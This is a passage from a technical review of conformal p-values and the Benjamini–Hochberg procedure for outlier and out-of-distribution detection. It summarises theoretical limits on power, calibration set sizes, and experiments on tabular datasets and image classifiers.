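inputs, rounded up. Suppose a batch of 10,000 inputs contains 50 outliers and α = 0.1. With 999 calibration points, this minimum is 100. Even if all 50 outliers outscore the whole calibration set, BH flags nothing unless at least 50 inliers get very small p-values as well. The outliers are enough on their own only if the minimum is 50 or lower, which requires n ≥ 1,999.

Hennhöfer and Preisach derive an upper limit on power from this condition. Lowering a p-value never reduces the number of flags, so power is highest when every outlier has the smallest possible p-value. BH then flags either all the outliers or nothing, and its power is the probability that it flags anything. Since all orderings of the inlier and calibration scores are equally likely, this probability depends only on n, m, m1 and α. In the example, the limit is about 0.8% with 999 calibration points, 9% with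 1,500 and 100% with 1,999.

The ceiling can fall slightly as the calibration set grows. For a batch of 1,000 inputs with five outliers and α = 0.1, it drops from 36.3% at n = 1,750 to 33.3% at n = 1,998, then jumps to 100% at n = 1,999. Between 1,750 and 1,998 calibration points, BH must flag at least six inputs to flag any. With only five outliers, an inlier must therefore outscore the entire calibration set, and each added calibration point makes that less likely.

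For a given share of outliers, the size of the batch does not matter. The outliers are enough on their own when n + 1 is at least 1/(α × share of outliers), which is 2,000 for a share of 0.5% and α = 0.1. Randomised p-values can fall below 1/(n + 1), but they do little to help. For any t below 1/(n + 1), an outlier that outscores every calibration point gets a randomised p-value of at most t with probability only (n + 1)t. Storey's correction divides α by the estimated share of inliers, so it usually gains almost nothing when 99.5% of the batch are inliers.

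### How many calibration points are enough

Real detectors don't separate outliers perfectly, so Mary and Roquain ask how large n must be for BH to find about as many outliers with conformal p-values as it would with exact ones, computed from the true inlier distribution. Their answer depends on k, the number of "detectable" outliers. Roughly, this is the number that BH with exact p-values would find with high probability, even at level α/2. They conclude that n should be about

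m / (αk).

If BH with exact p-values flags at least k of m inputs, its cutoff is at least αk/m. Conformal p-values from n calibration points are multiples of 1/(n + 1), so they can approximate that cutoff only if 1/(n + 1) is no larger than the cutoff. For the batch of 10,000 at α = 0.1, this means about 2,000 calibration points if all 50 outliers are detectable, 5,000 if only 20 are, and 100,000 if only one is. In a batch of the same size with 5,000 detectable outliers, about 20 calibration points are enough.

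Mary and Roquain checked the rule on simulated batches of 1,000 inputs with normally distributed scores and α = 0.2. In one setting, half of the inputs were outliers and about 250 were detectable, so the rule predicted a transition near n = 20. In another, ten inputs were stronger outliers and about eight were detectable, so the rule predicted a transition at n = 625. In both settings, power came close to that of exact p-values at around the predicted n.

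Mary and Roquain prove that when n is much smaller than m, no procedure that uses only the calibration and test scores can do better in general. For any such procedure, there are distributions for which either its false discovery rate (FDR) exceeds that of BH with exact p-values by at least 0.5 − α, or it has at least a one-in-four chance of finding fewer outliers than BH with exact p-values. The proof constructs two situations that are nearly impossible to tell apart from the data. In one, flagging the highest scores would produce many false flags, and in the other, not flagging them would miss real outliers.

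This is a worst-case result, so it need not hold for a batch with many clear outliers. The constants in the proofs are also very loose. At α = 0.1, if we compare with exact p-values at half that level, the impossibility result applies only when n is below about m/10,500. The corresponding guarantee of good power, with no assumption about how many outliers are detectable, begins at about n = 1,165m. The support for using m/(αk) without a large multiplier therefore comes from the simulations.

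### Why detectors with the same AUROC can differ

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated pairs of detectors with equal AUROC by choosing the distribution of the outliers' exact p-values. In one pair, both detectors had an AUROC of 0.9. Detector A gave most outliers fairly high scores but few of them extreme scores, while detector B gave many outliers extreme scores and scored others like ordinary inliers. Each batch had 1,000 inputs, 5% of them outliers, with n = 1,000 and α = 0.1.

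| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Outliers above the 99.5th percentile of inlier scores | 4.4% | 55% |
| Outliers below the median inlier score | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| Power with conformal p-values | 0.02% | 49.5% |
| Power with exact p-values | 0.1% | 52.3% |

Detector A is better at keeping outliers out of the lower half of the scores, which raises its AUROC but doesn't help BH flag them. If BH flagged exactly the 50 outliers, its cutoff would be 0.1 × 50/1,000 = 0.005, so it would flag only inputs that scored above about 99.5% of inliers. Tail recall is the share of outliers that score above such a high percentile of inlier scores. The relevant percentile depends on the batch. With 0.5% outliers instead of 5%, the cutoff would be 0.0005, and tail recall at the 99.95th percentile would matter.

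A short calculation predicts the power of both detectors in a large batch. Let π be the share of outliers and G(t) the share of outliers with exact p-values of at most t. The share of the whole batch with p-values of at most t is then (1 − π)t + πG(t). BH can use t as its cutoff only if this share is at least t/α, which we can rearrange as

G(t)/t ≥ 1 + (1/α − 1)/π.

The left side is how many times more likely an outlier is than an inlier to get a p-value of at most t. With π = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this ratio must be at least 181. For detector A it never exceeds 9, so BH normally flags nothing. For detector B, G(t) = t^(1/9), and the ratio reaches 181 at t = 0.0029. At that cutoff the detector finds 52% of outliers, which almost exactly matches the simulated power with exact p-values.

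Detector A fails even with exact p-values, so more calibration data can't help. A detector with a lower AUROC (0.8) but a high tail recall reached a power of 9.6% in the same design, compared with 0.02% for detector A.

In other simulations, inlier scores followed a normal distribution and outlier scores followed the same distribution shifted upwards. With an AUROC of 0.99, 0.5% outliers and n = 2,500, power was 18.0% with conformal p-values and 44.5% with exact p-values, so more calibration data would have helped. With an AUROC of 0.983, 2% outliers and n = 10,000, power was 46.7% with conformal p-values and 47.5% with exact p-values, so only a better detector could have raised it much.

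### Lucky calibration sets and larger batches

Power also varies between calibration sets of the same size. With an AUROC of 0.99, 2% outliers and n = m = 1,000, Hennhöfer and Preisach found an average power of 43.1%. But power was below about 10% for a tenth of the 400 simulated calibration sets and above 70% for another tenth.

The variation is large because very few calibration scores determine the result. If BH flags 20 of the 1,000 inputs, its cutoff is 0.002, and an input is flagged only if at most one calibration score is as high as its own. BH can therefore miss most of the outliers when the two highest calibration scores are unusually high. When they are unusually low, it flags more outliers but also more inliers.

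With 1% outliers, BH usually flags none of the true outliers and occasionally flags nearly all of them. It found at least one of the ten outliers in 12.8% of batches, and at least half of them also in 12.8%. The average power of 10.1% therefore doesn't describe a typical batch.

Whether BH flags an outlier also depends on the rest of the batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach put individual outliers in batches of different sizes and kept their scores and the calibration set fixed, so their p-values did not change. With an AUROC of 0.99 and n = 2,500, BH flagged the outlier 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 but 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250. Replacing nine of the inliers in the larger batch with outliers raised the rate to 69.9%.

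Splitting a large batch into small ones makes the FDR guarantee apply to each small batch separately, so most of the flags across all the batches can be false. Suppose an operator divides the batch of 10,000 inputs with 50 outliers into 1,000 batches of ten and uses n = 999 and α = 0.1. BH then keeps the FDR in each small batch to at most 10%. But at least 950 of the small batches contain only inliers, and BH flags something in 10% of those on average. The operator should therefore expect at least 95 false flags, compared with at most 50 true ones.

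### A hundred simulated practitioners

Bates and colleagues designed their experiments to separate average results from the results of a single practitioner. They simulated 100 practitioners, each with a separate dataset of 1,000 training inliers and 1,000 calibration inliers. Each practitioner trained a one-class support vector machine and screened 100 test batches of 1,000 inputs, 10% of them outliers. The share of flags that were false, averaged over a practitioner's 100 batches, estimates the FDR for that practitioner's calibration set.

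With a target FDR of α = 0.1, ordinary conformal p-values met the target on average over practitioners, but many individual practitioners had a higher FDR. With p-values adjusted to be valid for the calibration set in hand (δ = 0.1), at least 90% of practitioners met the target, but they found fewer outliers. Ordinary p-values gave individual practitioners similar protection only when the calibration set was very large.

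Bates and colleagues then repeated the exercise on seven labelled datasets with between 6 and 40 features, including credit card transactions and mammography data. They split the inliers at random many times to imitate different practitioners, each of whom had about 1,100 to 2,000 calibration points. The test batches had up to 2,000 inputs, and 10% were again outliers. The table gives results for an isolation forest and BH with Storey's correction at α = 0.2. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary p-values and the second is for adjusted ones. The 90th percentiles are taken over practitioners.

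| Dataset | Mean FDR | 90th-percentile FDR | Mean power | 90th-percentile power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 2.5% / 0.1% | 4.8% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Cover | 9.9% / 4.4% | 29.7% / 14.8% | 1.2% / 0.6% | 3.8% / 2.0% |
| Credit card | 19.1% / 16.2% | 22.8% / 20.2% | 67.9% / 61.1% | 78.2% / 74.6% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% / 13.1% | 23.0% / 16.8% | 75.4% / 68.4% | 82.5% / 75.3% |
| Mammography | 18.7% / 5.6% | 28.6% / 17.0% | 17.6% / 5.9% | 33.7% / 22.0% |
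| Digits | 20.2% / 5.2% | 26.6% / 17.3% | 41.7% / 9.6% | 62.9% / 35.5% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% / 16.3% | 22.8% / 19.8% | 98.1% / 98.0% | 98.4% / 98.3% |

With ordinary p-values, the mean FDR was at or below 20% on every dataset except Digits, where the excess was small enough to be noise. But on six of the seven datasets, at least a tenth of practitioners had an FDR above 20%. Adjusting the p-values lowered the 90th percentile of the FDR to about 20% or less on every dataset. The adjustment caused almost no loss of power on Shuttle but reduced power by more than three quarters on Digits.

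The FDR on ALOI and Cover is low because BH usually flagged no inputs on these datasets, which counts as an FDP of zero, so it is not a sign of success. With 2,000 calibration points and 2,000 test inputs, BH at α = 0.2 must flag at least five inputs or none.

The choice of detector affected power even more than the adjustment did. On Cover, replacing the isolation forest with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, raised power from 1.2% to 98.7%. On the credit card data, the same change lowered power from 67.9% to 0.6%. The one-class support vector machine found no outliers on either of these datasets, although it found every outlier on Shuttle.

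Power also depended strongly on α. With the isolation forest and ordinary p-values, power on the credit card data was 14.9% at α = 0.05, 38.3% at 0.1 and 67.9% at 0.2. On Digits it was 1.3%, 7.6% and 41.7% at the same levels. Storey's correction raised power only a little, as expected when 90% of inputs are inliers. Without it, power at α = 0.2 was 64.2% on the credit card data and 35.7% on Digits.

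When operators only need to know which groups of inputs contain outliers, they can often detect a much larger share of those groups than they could of individual outliers. Bates and colleagues put test inputs into groups of ten, combined the p-values in each group with Fisher's test, and applied BH to the groups. In the simulated version of this experiment, 90% of groups contained no outliers, and half of the inputs in each remaining group were outliers. On real data with a similar design, α = 0.1 and ordinary p-values, the procedure detected 96.8% of the contaminated groups on Digits and 59.9% on Mammography. When it had to identify individual outliers at the same α, it detected 7.6% of them on Digits and 5.9% on Mammography. This comparison favors group testing, because outliers in a real stream may not arrive together.

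### Eight datasets from ADBench

Hennhöfer and Preisach tried to find out what limits power on real data by changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used eight datasets from ADBench, a public collection for comparing anomaly detectors, and three detectors:

- an isolation forest;
- iNNE, which isolates points using their nearest neighbours in many small samples;
- HBOS, which builds a histogram of each feature and gives high scores to inputs with rare values.

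This makes 24 combinations of dataset and detector. For each one they split the data ten times, trained the detector on a quarter of the inliers, and divided the rest between calibration and testing. The standard batch had 100 inputs, five of them outliers, and α was 0.1. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC on each dataset. Tail recall is the share of outliers above the 99.5th percentile of inlier scores, and the last four columns give the power of BH with ordinary p-values.

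| Dataset | Detector | AUROC | Tail recall | n = 100 | n = 250 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | iNNE | 0.998 | 97.8% | 0.8% | 72.2% | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| PageBlocks | iNNE | 0.971 | 35.9% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Pendigits | Isolation forest | 0.970 | 20.6% | 0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Annthyroid | iNNE | 0.939 | 25.2% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
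| Mammography | Isolation forest | 0.884 | 17.8% | 0% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| Satellite | HBOS | 0.867 | 42.3% | 0% | 9.5% | 31.8% | 33.5% |
| Magic Gamma | iNNE | 0.779 | 21.2% | 0% | 3.0% | 12.7% | 13.4% |
| Campaign | HBOS | 0.773 | 7.0% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

With 100 calibration points, BH must flag at least ten inputs if it flags any. That is twice the number of outliers, and no detector could have power above 2.6%. With 250 points, the minimum falls to four and the limit on power rises to 100%. Power on Shuttle rose above 70% for all three detectors, but it stayed below 12% for the other 21 combinations of dataset and detector.

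Doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 points changed power by a median of 0.2 percentage points and never by more than 3.3. Switching detectors could have a much larger effect. On PageBlocks, power was 3.2% with HBOS and 25.0% with iNNE.

Even with 2,000 calibration points, power was below 15% for 17 of the 24 combinations. AUROC was a poor predictor of power, with a rank correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.92 for tail recall. In the table, Pendigits has a much higher AUROC than Satellite but only about an eighth of the power.

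Part of the 0.92 arises because the researchers measured tail recall and power on outliers from the same labelled pool. The figure is still useful evidence that the upper tail of the scores, not their overall ranking, determines how BH performs on real data.

Power can be much lower than tail recall because BH becomes stricter when few inputs stand out. On Pendigits, about one outlier in five scores above the 99.5th percentile of inliers, so a typical batch contains one such outlier. If BH flags just one input, the p-value cutoff is 0.001 instead of 0.005, so that outlier must score above about 99.9% of inliers.

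The same effect appeared when Hennhöfer and Preisach added inliers to batches with a single outlier. As the batch grew from 10 to 100 inputs, the outlier's p-value stayed the same, but the median probability of flagging it fell from 22% to 4% for HBOS, from 28% to 7% for the isolation forest and from 33% to 9% for iNNE.

BH's error rate was consistent with the theory. In the standard design with 2,000 calibration points, the estimated FDR was above 10% for five of the 24 combinations, but sampling error could explain each excess.

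### What protection against an unlucky calibration set costs

Hennhöfer and Preisach also measured the cost of the Simes adjustment at three values of δ. In simulations with an AUROC of 0.983, 50 outliers in batches of 1,000, and α = 0.1, mean power was:

| Calibration points | Ordinary p-values | δ = 0.20 | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 5,000 | 60.8% | 51.5% | 48.1% | 42.4% |

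With 1,000 calibration points and δ = 0.1, BH on adjusted p-values flags either no inputs or at least 46, and this detector rarely gives that many inputs extreme scores. With 5,000 points, the minimum is ten. However, with ordinary p-values and 1,000 points, the estimated FDR exceeded 10% for 31% of calibration sets, compared with at most 2% after the adjustment.

On the eight ADBench datasets, with 2,000 calibration points and δ = 0.1, the adjustment reduced median power from 10.3% to 0.7%. Only the three combinations that used Shuttle kept at least half of their power. With ordinary p-values, the estimated FDR was above 10% for a median of 37% of calibration sets. The adjustment lowered that share to at most 5% for every combination, but mostly by preventing BH from flagging anything.

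These losses look much worse than the drop in power of about seven percentage points that Bates and colleagues found on the credit card and KDDCup99 data. The studies used different adjustments, but batch design also explains much of the gap. In the ADBench experiment, BH had to flag at least three inputs when only five outliers were present. In Bates and colleagues' largest batches, it had to flag roughly 23 when 200 were present, so a detector could miss most of the outliers and still produce enough small p-values for BH.

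They also show theoretically that the loss of power from the asymptotic adjustment becomes negligible when the calibration set is large enough and BH flags many inputs. The same is roughly true of the Monte Carlo adjustment, which they used on the real datasets, but not of the Simes adjustment.

### Outliers that nobody has collected

An operator with only clean data can calculate the smallest possible number of flags and, for an assumed number of outliers, an upper bound on power. These calculations can rule out a design but can't show that it will work. To estimate AUROC or tail recall, the operator needs labelled outliers, and Hennhöfer and Preisach warn that known outliers may not resemble the ones that arrive after deployment.

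In the experiments on Cover and the credit card data, an operator who chose the local outlier factor because it found 98.7% of the outliers on one dataset would have found almost none on the other. The p-values were valid on both datasets, so checking the false-alarm rate on clean data would not have revealed the failure.

Benchmarks also make future outliers look more predictable than they may be. Researchers draw test outliers at random from a fixed labelled collection, so the outliers used to compare detectors are of the same kinds as those used to measure power. A new type of fraud may produce quite different scores. In simulations, researchers choose the outliers' score distribution themselves. This lets them study how power depends on n, m and α, but it doesn't tell them which distribution a deployed detector will face.

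Hennhöfer and Preisach chose their eight datasets so that the detectors would find at least some outliers, because they couldn't see the effects of calibration if scoring failed completely. Their median power of about 10% may therefore be optimistic for tabular data in general. Scoring did fail completely on ALOI, one of the seven datasets Bates and colleagues used. At α = 0.2, none of the three detectors found more than 0.3% of its outliers on average.

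Even for known types of outlier, estimates of tail recall can be imprecise. Pendigits had only 125 labelled outliers for testing, so its tail recall of about 21% has a standard error of nearly four percentage points from the choice of outliers alone. With 20 labelled outliers, the standard error would be about nine points.

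## Experiments on image classifiers

Most of the real datasets in the experiments so far were tables, and the detectors used their columns directly. This approach works poorly for photographs because what makes an image unusual rarely shows in its raw pixels. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) gives the example of a dog with cat-like fur, which can be closer to a cat, pixel by pixel, than two breeds of cat are to each other. Researchers therefore take the outlier score from inside a neural network, usually the one that classifies the images.

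### Scores from inside a network

A classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers called features. The last layer produces one number per class, a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into class probabilities that add up to 1. Detectors use these quantities in several ways:

- Softmax confidence is the largest class probability. Its negative serves as an outlier score, so an image looks unusual when the network favours no class strongly.
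- Energy is −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + …), where f₁, f₂ and so on are the logits. It is high when all the logits are low.
- Feature distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. One version uses the nearest neighbours. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the average of the closest class and gives more weight to directions in which images of that class vary little.
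- Layer statistics draw on many layers instead of only the last. A Gram score, for example, checks whether products of pairs of features stay within the range they had on the training images.

Ranking the new image's score among those of n held-out inliers gives a conformal p-value. The network counts as part of the detector, so it must not have been trained on the held-out images. Published networks have usually been trained on the whole training set, so researchers who use them need other images for calibration, and each one taken from the test set leaves one fewer for measuring the results.

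### Combining scores and screening images

A score that works well on one kind of outlier can fail on another, so many image detectors combine several scores. They often use the same tools that operators use to screen a batch of inputs, including the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), but the error rate has a different meaning in each case.

A detector that combines K scores has K p-values for each image and flags the image if BH rejects at least one of the K hypotheses. If the image is an inlier, all K hypotheses are true, so any rejection is false, and the false discovery proportion is 1 if the detector flags the image and 0 otherwise. The false discovery rate (FDR) is then the probability of flagging that inlier. With an FDR target of 10%, the detector flags up to 10% of inliers.

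An operator who screens m images gets one p-value and makes one decision for each image, and a target of 10% means that on average at most 10% of the flags are false. If the operator instead uses a combined test with a 10% false-alarm rate, most of the flags can be wrong when outliers are rare, as with any fixed threshold.

The proof that BH works for conformal p-values from a shared calibration set covers different images with one score each. It doesn't apply to combining the K scores of a single image, which can depend on each other in any way because they are all computed from that image.

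### From thousands of channels to one p-value

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, combined evidence from every layer of a network. A layer of an image network consists of many channels, each of which produces a grid of numbers. Their method, MaSF, has four steps:

1. It takes the largest number in each channel's grid and compares it with the values from training images of one class. This gives a p-value that is small if the number is unusually high or unusually low.
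2. It combines the p-values within each layer by the Simes test, which takes the smallest value of (number of channels) × (ith-smallest p-value)/i. It then converts the result into a p-value for the layer.
3. It combines the layers by Fisher's test.
4. It ranks the result among those of held-out images of the same class.

This order suits outliers whose evidence appears in only a few channels of each layer but across many layers. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 96.4% of outliers on average, compared with 90.1% with the two tests swapped. Using only the best single layer that the researchers tried, near the end of the network, lowered detection to 64.7%.

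Dependence between layers would normally invalidate Fisher's test, as it does for p-values that share a calibration set. The final p-value is still valid here because the last step treats the whole calculation as one outlier score and compares it with the scores of held-out images instead of the chi-square distribution. The held-out images have the same dependence between their layers.

The method produces a p-value for each class. Haroush and colleagues prove that flagging an image only when its largest p-value is at most α keeps the false-alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets, at or below α. This holds because the p-value for the image's true class is valid, and the largest p-value is never below it.

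Using only the class the network predicts is less cautious, because the prediction may be wrong. For this version, Haroush and colleagues bound the false-alarm rate by α × accuracy + (1 − accuracy), which is 9.75% for a network with 95% accuracy and α = 5%. Their proof assumes that correctly classified images are no more likely to get small p-values than other inliers. Without this assumption, the bound is α plus the network's error rate, or 10% in the same example.

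The published algorithm also misplaces the 1 added in the conformal p-value, so an inlier that scores higher than every calibration image gets p = 0. With 800 calibration images, this raises the false-alarm rate at α = 5% by about 0.1 percentage points, but it would matter more in a screening procedure.

The main experiment used two types of network, ResNet-34 and DenseNet, trained on three image collections: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. The outliers came from other collections. At a 5% false-alarm rate, MaSF detected 96.4% of outliers over 18 combinations of networks and image collections, compared with 94.9% for the Gram score and 46.7% for softmax confidence. MaSF's worst result was 83.7%, for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 with SVHN as the outliers.

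The researchers estimated all the distributions from training images and set the threshold on test inliers to make their results comparable with earlier work, but this breaks the guarantee. They then ran a valid version on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 800 held-out images per class for calibration and 200 for checking. The p-values were close to uniform, and average detection was 98.1%, the same as for the invalid version on those 12 combinations. CIFAR-100, the hardest of the three collections in the main experiment, had too few images per class for this check.

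### Several conformal p-values for one image

In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) convert each of the K scores into a conformal p-value, then combine the p-values. They show why adding up the scores can fail. If an outlier raises one score by one unit and lowers another by the same amount, the sum has the same distribution as for inliers, so a test based on it can't detect the change.

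Their rule sorts the K p-values and flags the image if, for any i, the ith-smallest is at most

αi / (C × K), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K is the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction for dependence. The factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. The probability that an inlier's p-value falls below a given one of the K limits depends on the calibration set and follows a Beta distribution. If n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all K probabilities are at most 1 + ε times their limits, so the false-alarm rate for that calibration set is at most α.

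With K = 11, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the rule flags an image if at least one p-value is at most 0.0015, or at least two are at most 0.0030, and so on, up to all eleven being at most 0.0166. For δ = 0.1, the condition in the paper requires about 10,600 calibration images, but adding up the individual failure probabilities directly shows that 5,000 are enough.

Magesh and colleagues combined Mahalanobis and Gram scores from several layers with the energy score, giving 11 scores on ResNet-34 and nine on DenseNet. The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates over four outlier collections, with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

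| Score | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 82.8–91.0% | 82.8–93.0% |
| Gram, summed over layers | 92.3–96.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| Energy | 73.2–81.2% | 42.4–96.9% |
| All scores combined | 97.0–98.0% | 94.6–97.8% |

The main benefit of combining scores is consistency. On DenseNet, energy alone detected 96.9% of the outliers from LSUN, a collection of scenes, but only 42.4% of those from SVHN, and an operator would not know in advance which kind to expect. Adding scores did not always improve detection. With SVHN as the inliers and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the Mahalanobis scores from several layers detected 97.6% of the outliers on DenseNet, and adding the other scores lowered this to 95.2%.

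The observed false-alarm rates stayed below the theoretical limit in all four combinations of network and inlier dataset. But the 5,000 calibration images came from the training splits of the datasets used to pre-train the networks. If a network had learned from those images, they were not exchangeable with new ones, so the theorem does not apply.

*Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022) makes stronger assumptions about the scores. It applies ordinary BH to the p-values computed by several networks for one image, and its guarantee requires these p-values to be independent or positively dependent in a suitable way.

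Reehorst and Schniter return to calibrating only the final score, so they don't need to correct for dependence. They combine up to 24 scores with a formula that squares the unusual ones and gives little weight to the ordinary ones. They use the Beta distribution to adjust the p-value cutoff for the particular calibration set they have.

With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and a 5% false-alarm rate, their 24-score detector found 86.2% of outliers on average, compared with 82.4% for SupCSI, an earlier detector it builds on. It found 99.3% of outliers from SVHN but only 54.3% from CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the inliers. SupCSI did better on CIFAR-100, finding 59.8%. These figures come from thresholds set on the test data, so they measure the quality of the score but don't test the conformal cutoff.

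### How finite test sets flatter a detector

Benchmark figures are estimates from a limited number of images. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all cutoffs. Another common figure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, the share of inliers flagged at the cutoff that catches 95% of outliers. Some papers use the same name for the share of outliers missed when 95% of inliers pass. If the test inliers include few unusual images by chance, both figures make the detector look better than it is.

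Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, used about 530,000 extra images from SVHN to show how the share of inliers flagged varies with the calibration set. They split the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and, for each set, measured the share of the remaining inliers with p ≤ 0.1. These shares closely followed the Beta distribution that theory predicts.

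Their remedy replaces every false-positive rate on the ROC curve with Bates and colleagues' upper bound, which holds at all cutoffs at once. The area under the new curve is the "conformal AUROC".

They applied the correction, with δ = 0.01, to 18 detectors on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that divides outliers into "near" ones, which resemble the inliers, and "far" ones, which don't. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes of photographs. The table gives the AUROC in percent before and after the correction for four of the detectors.

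| Inliers and type of outlier | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 87.7 / 86.6 | 86.9 / 85.9 | 86.7 / 85.5 | 90.7 / 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 91.0 / 90.0 | 91.7 / 90.9 | 90.2 / 89.1 | 93.1 / 92.2 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4 / 78.9 | 80.8 / 79.4 | 58.8 / 56.9 | 80.3 / 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.6 / 76.0 | 79.7 / 78.2 | 70.1 / 68.3 | 82.3 / 80.9 |
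| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3 / 81.9 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 62.5 / 60.7 | 81.8 / 80.3 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.2 / 88.8 | 91.1 / 89.7 | 74.9 / 73.1 | 93.5 / 92.3 |

Across all 18 detectors and six settings, the correction lowered the AUROC by between 0.8 and 2.0 points. The average loss was about 1.5 points for near outliers and 1.4 for far ones. The type of outlier had a much larger effect on the AUROC itself. On ImageNet-200, the nearest-neighbour detector scored nearly 12 points lower on near outliers than on far ones.

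A loss of 1.5 points is large compared with the gaps between leading detectors. On near outliers for CIFAR-100, the best four were within 0.4 points of each other. However, the correction does not show that their ranking is arbitrary, because all the detectors were tested on the same images and an unusually easy set would have helped them all. On ADBench, the collection of mostly tabular datasets, the corrections varied more and were generally larger because the test sets were smaller.

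The correction accounts only for the sampling of inliers. Novello and colleagues do not adjust the detection rates, so a small or unrepresentative set of outliers can still make a detector look better than it is. The correction lowers AUROC only modestly, because AUROC is computed over all cutoffs, but it has a much larger effect at strict cutoffs. With 10,000 inliers and δ = 0.01, the Simes adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.0001 to about 0.0009. This matters a great deal to an operator looking for rare outliers, who depends on recall at strict cutoffs.

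### Conformal p-values after special training

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) trains the network to separate inliers from artificial outliers created in its feature space. Each outlier is made by starting from the average of a class and moving in a direction in which the class's images vary little. The movement stops at a random point between the distances at which the Mahalanobis score reaches the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration scores. This makes the outliers neither trivially easy to recognise nor indistinguishable from real inliers. An extra term in the training objective pushes the scores of inliers and artificial outliers apart.

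This use of calibration scores borrows from conformal prediction but gives no guarantee, because the network keeps changing in response to those scores. After training, Karzanov and Detyniecki rank new images against a separate held-out set. They compute a p-value for each class and keep the largest, as in the cautious version of MaSF.

The experiments used outliers from the same field as the inliers, such as unfamiliar dog breeds, defective industrial objects and eye diseases absent from the training data. In Colored MNIST, the outliers were handwritten digits in the wrong colours. With the ordinary energy score, the method had an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 92.0% for the best competitor. The conformal p-values did much worse. The experiments included three versions of the training objective, and the energy score results are for the third.

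| Dataset | Training images | AUROC with energy | AUROC with conformal p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 60,000 | 99.5% | 98.8%, 98.9%, 76.0% |
| MVTec (industrial objects) | 1,319 | 95.6% | 50.9%, 63.7%, 70.6% |
| Stanford Dogs | 1,394 | 99.6% | 50.0%, 50.0%, 2.4% |
| Retinopathy (eye scans) | 28,086 | 79.2% | 67.6%, 37.6%, 31.1% |

Karzanov and Detyniecki suggest that the calibration sets for MVTec and Stanford Dogs were too small once divided by class. Colored MNIST, by comparison, had about 600 calibration images per class. Small sets allow only a few distinct p-values. The resulting ties pull AUROC towards 50%, which could explain the two results of exactly 50.0% on Stanford Dogs.

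It can't easily explain the 2.4%, which means nearly every outlier looked more ordinary than the inliers. Reversing the ranking would give 97.6%, so the problem there probably lies in the score or its sign. The results below 40% on Retinopathy, a much larger dataset, also suggest a problem with the score. Karzanov and Detyniecki describe this part of their work as exploratory. They report no false-alarm rates at a chosen α, so the experiment doesn't test whether the p-values are valid.

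### Screening images for rare outliers

The experiments described so far in this section measure detection rates, AUROC or false alarms for single images, but not the FDR over a stream of images. A detector can do well on all the single-image measures and still be of little use when outliers are rare. If MaSF kept its average detection rate of 96.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate on 10,000 images with 50 outliers, it would find about 48 of the outliers and raise about 498 false flags, so 91% of its flags would be wrong.

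*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) uses Fisher's method to combine scores from generative models, which learn the distribution of the images, into one p-value per image. It then applies BH to a pool of inlier and outlier test sets. For models trained on CIFAR images, BH kept the FDR within its target only when the target was above a certain level. Outliers made up a large share of the pool, so with valid p-values the FDR should have been well below the target. The excess suggests that the smallest p-values were too small.

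Three later papers concentrate on the decision rule instead of the score:

- Ma, Zou and Liu (2024), in *A Provable Decision Rule for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a generalised form of BH and prove that it controls the FDR. On several image benchmarks, it did better than a fixed threshold.
- Ma, Wu and Liu (2025), in *A Closer Look at Generalized BH Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, study how the calibration set affects this procedure and propose a version that works better when the set is small.
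- Ma, Zou and Liu (2025), in *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend FDR control to online testing, where inputs arrive one after another.

The first and third papers also prove that the false-positive rate tends to zero, but only if the scores follow a particular family of bell-shaped distributions.

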